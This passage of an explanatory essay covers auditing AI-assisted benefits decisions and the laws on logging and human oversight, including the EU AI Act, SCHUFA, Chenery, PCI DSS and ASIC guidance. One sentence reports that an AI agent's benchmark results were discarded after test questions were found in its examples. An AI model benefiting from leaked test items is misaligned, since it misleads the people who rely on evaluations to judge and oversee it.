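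The office can reduce the problem by using methods that fail in different ways. A program that recalculates the average without the largest payment does not interpret labels, so it would find the £900 claim whatever the employer had called the payment. If possible, the screening model should also come from a different developer than the advice system. Auditors should still read randomly chosen cases themselves, checking the payslips as well as the payroll report.

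### What follows a finding

When the auditors find that a caseworker accepted a wrong recommendation, the first task is to correct that case. For the £900 claim, the office recalculates the average as £1,610, grants the claim and pays what it owes from March. If the office does nothing more, everyone else affected by the same error still has a wrong refusal.

To find them, the auditors have to describe the fault in terms that software can search for. They could start by comparing the payroll data stored with each decision against the employers' current reports and listing every payment whose label has since changed from "salary" to "arrears". This search is precise, but it misses payments whose label the employer never corrected. A wider search would list every refusal in which removing one unusual payment brings the average below the limit. Both searches rely on the payment data that the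 office stored with each decision.

Suppose the office refused 36,000 claims in the 60 working days that the faulty version of the model ran, and the wider search returns 540 of them.

| What the auditors read | Time per claim | Working days for two auditors |
|---|---|---|
| All 36,000 refusals, in full | 25 minutes | 1,071 |
| The 540 search results, in full | 25 minutes | 16 |
| The 540 search results, checking only whether the payment was a one-off | 5 minutes | 3 |

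Before they rely on the search, the auditors should confirm that it returns the £900 claim, which they already know to be wrong. They should also read a random sample of the refusals it left out. The office needs to set aside time for this work, since the auditors can't read new cases while they are tracing old ones. It should then contact the affected claimants itself, because most of them have no reason to suspect a mistake.

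No search is necessary when a fault affects every case. After Kapoor and colleagues found the test questions in one agent's examples, they discarded all of that agent's results on those tasks. Similarly, if the benefits office found that the system had used the wrong income limit for a week, it would have to recalculate every claim from that week.

The office must also decide what to do with the system. A new version may already be running by the time an appeal exposes the fault, so someone should test it on the old inputs to see whether it makes the same mistake. If it does, the decision depends largely on whether the office can recognise affected claims in advance. In this case it can, so it could keep the system running and send those claims to a person until the supplier corrects the fault. The search found 540 refusals in 60 days, or nine a day, and a caseworker could reconstruct nine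 claims in under four hours. If nobody can tell which claims are at risk, or the possible harm is too serious to risk in the meantime, the office should stop using the recommendations.

A correction can introduce new errors. If the supplier makes the model ignore large payments, the model may treat genuine pay rises as one-offs and recommend benefits for people who don't qualify. Before using the corrected version, the office should test it on the 540 claims and on a random sample of others. Any screening model may also need a new criterion, since the old one described a fault that should no longer occur.

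Auditors usually don't have the authority to stop a system or order a change. The office should name a manager who does, and require an answer to each finding by a fixed date. It should keep the answer with the finding, in a record that the next auditor can follow:

| Entry | For the £900 claim |
|---|---|
| Fault, and who found it | The system counted back pay as regular income; the appeal officer |
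| Search, and who ran it | Refusals that depended on one unusual payment; an auditor |
| Claims affected | 540 possible, with the result for each |
| Decision on the system, and who made it | Keep it running, with nine claims a day going to a caseworker; the head of benefits |
| Correction, and who tested it | The supplier's new version; an auditor, on old claims |
| Next check | 100 claims with unusual payments, one month later |

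A manager may reasonably decide to leave a minor fault alone because correcting it would cost more than it saves. That decision belongs in the record too, with the manager's name and reasons. If the fault later turns out to be serious, an investigator can see that the office knew about it and who chose to leave it.

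## What the law requires of records and of reviewers

A law can require an organisation to keep records, to have somebody read them, or to give reviewers real power over the outcome. An organisation can meet one of these duties and neglect the others. The hypothetical benefits office could keep a complete log of the £900 claim and never have anyone read it, or it could let caseworkers reject any recommendation without giving them the information they need to judge it. Laws about AI tend to be more precise about keeping records than about reading them. The clearest duties to read logs are in older rules on information security.

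### When the EU's rules start to apply

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. These include many systems that help decide who receives public benefits, who gets a job interview or who can borrow money. If the benefits office were in an EU country, its supplier would be the provider, which develops or markets the system, and the office would be the deployer, which uses it.

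The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, three days after publication, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, lists the new dates.

| High-risk system | Date for the main duties |
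|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as benefits, recruitment and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities, already in use when the duties begin | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| Other systems already in use when the duties begin | Only after a significant change in design |

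A benefits office that installed its system in November 2027 and left the design alone would therefore have until August 2030 to comply.

It is less clear whether two articles apply yet. Article 72, on monitoring by providers, and Article 86, on explanations, are outside the chapter that the EU postponed, so on a literal reading they have applied since 2 August 2026. But both concern high-risk systems, and the article that defines that category does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A court might conclude that they cover no systems until then.

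### What the logs must contain and how long they must last

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.

The Act doesn't list what the logs of most systems must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Logs of these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for benefits advice, so the office's log could arguably satisfy Article 12 without a copy of the four payments, the screen the caseworker saw or the reason the caseworker gave.

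Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If a claim is refused in early March, the six months end in early September. The appeal officer who opened the £900 claim in June would find the log, but a court hearing the case in October might not. An office that knows its appeals often take a year would struggle to defend six months as "appropriate". Fujitsu's original retention period for Horizon was 18 months, three times the EU minimum, and it still proved too short.

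The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Years after a refusal, an investigator might therefore find documentation of how the designers meant the model to treat back pay, but no remaining log of how it treated this claimant's back pay.

The phrase "under their control" also matters, because a supplier that runs the software on its own servers may hold all the logs. Neither article sets out how the office would get them or what it would pay. The office should settle both points in its contract, given what happened when the Post Office had to pay for extra requests.

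### Draft standards on logging and oversight

Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into instructions for engineers. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging, went out for comment in May 2026 and is planned for publication in May 2027. It defines traceability as being able to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

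This test requires less than a reconstructable trail, which also covers what the person saw and did. A system could pass it for the £900 claim, because model 4.2 was the approved version and was being used for its intended purpose when it counted back pay as salary.

The draft is stricter about retention than the Act. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to ensure that logs last until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. An eviction after a wrong refusal might count as irreversible harm. The draft also counts an expected change that fails to happen as an event, so a log could show that a caseworker never opened the payment list. Its definition of harm includes interference with people's rights even when they don't know about it.

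A companion standard on human oversight is at a similar stage. The German consultation on it was due to close on 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that an international standard on AI logging, which the European draft relies on, had reached its final draft by June. The European standards bodies adopted a related standard on quality management on 12 July (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*).

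According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard after it is adopted and, if it reflects the Act accurately, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. Only after listing can a provider that follows the standard claim a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it complies with the matching parts of the Act. A provider designing a system now can use the draft standards as a guide, but following them doesn't give it that presumption.

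### Explanations for the person affected

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects on them, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

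For the £900 claim, the office would have to explain that the system recommended refusal, that a caseworker accepted the recommendation and that the average depended on the February payment. It can explain this accurately only if it recorded those facts. Article 86 therefore affects record-keeping in practice, although it doesn't list any records to keep.

EU data-protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the company responsible for the assessment had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because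 the customer could not use it to understand or challenge the result.

The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. The changed-input test does this for the £900 claim. If the payment had been labelled "arrears", the average would have been £1,610 and the claim would have passed. The office could give that explanation only if it had kept the records needed for a replay.

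Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer should receive. An explanation from the company that made the score may still be incomplete or wrong, and the customer can do little to check it without the underlying records.

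### Reasons given at the time

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge a federal agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision.

Suppose a federal agency had refused the £900 claim because of the claimant's income. In court, its lawyers realise that the average was wrong, but they notice that the claimant also missed a filing deadline. They can't use the deadline to defend the refusal, because the agency did not rely on it. The court would normally send the case back to the agency, which could then explain its original reason more fully or make a new decision based on the deadline. The claimant could challenge that new decision.

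The rule gives an agency a strong motive to record its reasons when it makes a decision, but has less effect on whether those reasons are honest. US courts are generally reluctant to question officials about their thinking, so a court would often accept a standard paragraph pasted into the file by software as the agency's reason. But in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, after evidence from outside the official file suggested that officials had contrived it. As with an AI agent's log, it took another source to show that the record was misleading.

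*Chenery* applies to federal agencies. A private insurer can often defend a denial with reasons it thought of later, unless its contract or another law prevents this.

A decision can also fail because nobody outside the supplier can check it. The Houston school district used software to rate teachers by their estimated effect on pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The software company treated its methods as trade secrets, and the district did not verify the scores. Even the teachers' expert, who had limited access to the company's materials, could not reproduce the scores.

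In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial. The judge reasoned that a typing mistake or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and that teachers had no meaningful way to find out. He did not require the company to publish its code. He suggested that if a public body can't combine secret software with a fair procedure, the remedy is to stop using the scores for such decisions.

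Some accounts overstate the ruling. The judge rejected the teachers' other claims, including the argument that the scores were too irrational to use. The case then settled before trial, so no court finally decided that the system was unlawful. In the settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. Even so, an organisation that buys an advice system may be unable to defend a decision if its contract prevents anyone from replaying the recommendation behind it.

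### Duties to read the records

Several articles of the AI Act connect the logs it requires to the people responsible for monitoring. Article 12 requires logs that support monitoring by the deployer under Article 26 and by the provider under Article 72. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret those logs. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, to inform the provider. Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance, some of which may come from deployers. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to monitor it and detect anomalies.

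The Act requires monitoring, and it would be hard to monitor most systems without looking at any logs. But none of these articles specifies how often somebody must read a log, whether they must examine individual cases, or how many. The benefits office could watch a daily chart of refusals, which would miss any long-standing fault, and argue that it was monitoring the system.

Article 13 requires the instructions to include the frequency of any necessary maintenance. A provider could add a schedule for reading records there, such as "examine 100 random cases a month". Because Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the instructions when using the system, the schedule would probably bind the deployer. Providers have mixed incentives to include one, because it makes the product look like more work but lets them blame a customer who ignores it.

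The July amendment made the EU less likely to set a detailed schedule. The Commission was originally due to adopt binding rules on the contents of providers' monitoring plans by February 2026, but it now has until September 2027 to issue guidance with a template instead. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* notes that the draft logging standard covers events that help deployers monitor a system. However, CEN intends the standard mainly for organisations that put systems on the market or into service, so it may do little to organise how an office that buys a system reads its logs.

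The Act sets firmer duties for a deployer that finds a serious problem. If the office has reason to think that normal use of the system may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The law counts only risks beyond what is reasonable and acceptable, so one mislabelled payment would probably not qualify, though a fault that wrongly refused hundreds of people might. In that case, the office could break the law by keeping the system running while a caseworker handled the affected claims, even though this seemed sensible on practical grounds.

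The US HIPAA security rule, which protects electronic health records, requires healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors to have procedures to "regularly review" records of system activity, such as audit logs and access reports. It leaves them to decide what "regularly" means. They must keep the documentation the rule requires for six years, though it is debatable whether this includes every raw log.

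PCI DSS is the payment-card industry's private security standard, which card companies and banks enforce through contracts. Businesses that handle card data must review their most important security logs at least once a day and use a written risk analysis to decide how often to review the rest. They must also follow up on anomalies and keep logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months available immediately.

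The standard now requires software to carry out the daily review, because nobody could read millions of entries by hand. A person may therefore see only what the software flags, and, as in the benefits office, the software may miss cases or raise tiresome false alarms. Security logs are also easier to screen than benefits decisions, because 5,000 login attempts in an hour look suspicious, while a wrong refusal looks much like a right one. The benefits office could copy the fixed review interval and the duty to follow up, but it would still need people to examine cases.

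Guidance from Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, comes closer to what an advice system needs. *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016) covers software that gives investment advice with little or no human involvement. ASIC expects firms to employ people who understand the rules and risks behind the algorithm, and people qualified to review the advice it produces. Firms should have the staff and technology to review advice in good time, test the algorithm, and suspend the service if an error is likely to cause losses. They should also be able to reconstruct changes to the algorithm over seven years.

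| Rule | What somebody must read | How often | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whatever monitoring requires | No interval | Six months for logs |
| HIPAA security rule | Records of system activity | "Regularly" | Six years for required documentation |
| PCI DSS | Security logs | Daily for the most important | 12 months |
| ASIC guidance | The advice given to clients | In good time, with no fixed interval | Seven years for changes to the algorithm |

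ASIC's guidance is the only one of the four that expressly calls for people to examine the advice itself. In it, the regulator explains how firms can meet broader legal duties, so it has less force than a statute, and it too lets firms decide how many cases to review. It would be hard to set one number for every firm, because thirty-three cases a day would be ample for an adviser with 50 clients but very few for a bank with a million. A law could instead require each organisation to set its own review interval and sample size, justify them in writing and keep evidence that the reviews took place, much as PCI DSS does for less important logs.

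### Duties to give reviewers real power

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations. Reviewers who are aware of the bias still need the underlying documents, such as a payslip, and time to read them.

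Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Competence includes an adequate understanding of AI, according to the explanatory text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. The article does not list time, but a claimant's lawyer could argue that a caseworker with 4.2 minutes for a 25-minute task lacks "necessary support". The office could reply that the same article leaves it free to organise its own resources.

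For remote biometric identification, the Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

EU data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Whether the right applies therefore depends partly on whether a machine really made the decision. There are exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent.

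The Court of Justice widened this protection in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and sells the score to banks. It argued that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused loans in almost all cases where the score was poor.

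The court was also concerned about access to information. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, a rejected customer would have to ask the bank how the score was produced, and the bank usually wouldn't know. Treating the score as a decision gives the customer rights against the company that has this information.

The ruling makes it harder to avoid the law by having a person sign off at the end, but it leaves open how strongly someone must rely on a score for the law to apply. A bank's reviewers may often agree with a score without deferring to it, so a court would need records of their reviews to decide how far the bank relied on the score. Without those records, the bank would be in a weak position.

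Since 5 February 2026, UK law has explicitly treated a decision as solely automated unless it had "meaningful human involvement". This wording is in section 50A of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which covers law enforcement. The UK's general data-protection rules use the same test for other organisations. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. *SCHUFA* does not bind UK courts because it was decided after Brexit, but they may take it into account.

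If a significant decision fails the test, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The police can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided they reconsider the decision as soon as practicable with meaningful human involvement. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that define particular kinds of involvement as meaningful or not.

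The UK used to prohibit most significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. It now generally permits them with safeguards, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data. This makes the test of meaningful involvement more important for claimants. If the benefits office persuades a court that its caseworkers were meaningfully involved, claimants lose those safeguards and must rely on ordinary appeals. The office therefore has a reason to overstate what its caseworkers do.

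The Act does not define "meaningful", but the ICO published draft guidance on the term in March 2026. In its draft impact assessment, the ICO promised a revised assessment alongside the final guidance, so organisations should treat the March wording as provisional unless the ICO has confirmed it.

The assessment shows how loosely people use the terms. It defines automated decision-making as having no meaningful human involvement, but cites a survey of financial firms in which 55% of AI applications involved automated decision-making and only 2% of those uses were fully autonomous. The firms were probably using a broader definition than the law does; otherwise, the other 98% all had people whose involvement was not meaningful.

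Arizona has a narrower and more concrete rule for health insurers. House Bill 2175, passed in 2025 and in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. That includes recommendations from AI, a simple list such as Cigna's PxDx, or a junior colleague.

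Signing 50 denials in ten seconds would be very hard to reconcile with such a law, but it would be harder to detect a reviewer who took longer and still didn't consider each case. The rule applies only to denials, so it protects patients from wrongful refusals but provides no comparable check on wrongly approved treatment or requests still awaiting a decision.

### The argument that oversight duties make matters worse

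Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks many of these duties are a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require officials to keep discretion, and some require human input to be meaningful.

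Green first objects that people can't reliably do what these policies require. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and often can't tell which is which. He also objects that the policies make flawed systems more acceptable. A government can answer criticism of an inaccurate risk score by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If the official then approves a wrong recommendation, they take much of the blame that would otherwise fall on the agency that bought the system and the company that built it.

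He proposes moving the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. For the benefits office, this might mean testing whether caseworkers catch deliberately planted errors before the system handles real claims. If they caught only 10% of wrong refusals, the office could not present their approval as a safeguard. It would have to redesign the review, show that the system was accurate enough without it, or give up the system.

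The AI Act contains a weaker version of this idea. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private deployers must assess a high-risk system's likely effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe the human oversight measures, and the deployer must notify the authorities of the results. It does not have to include evidence that the measures work, and nobody has to approve it.

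One reply to Green is that human oversight sometimes works. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a tool's scores when a technical fault had made the scores wrong. But they had information that the tool lacked, and Green could fairly answer that an agency should have to show the same is true of its own staff.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A person can also treat a claimant with dignity, explain a decision, slow down a process that is moving too fast or take responsibility for the result. They say lawmakers should state which of these jobs the person has and design the whole process around it. A caseworker who catches few errors might still be worth having if claimants can talk to them, as long as the office does not present the conversation as a check on accuracy.

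Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes institutions that check the overseers as well as the AI. He keeps human oversight but, like Green, does not assume that it works.

Green's criticism is strongest against duties that require only a person's presence, and weaker against a rule that requires an organisation to measure what its reviewers catch and act on the result. His own proposal has a similar weakness, since an approval board could approve systems as readily as a caseworker accepts refusals. Evidence gathered before launch can also go out of date when the supplier changes the model or the office raises its daily quota. An agency would have to repeat the tests while the system was running, and somebody with the power to stop it would have to read the results.
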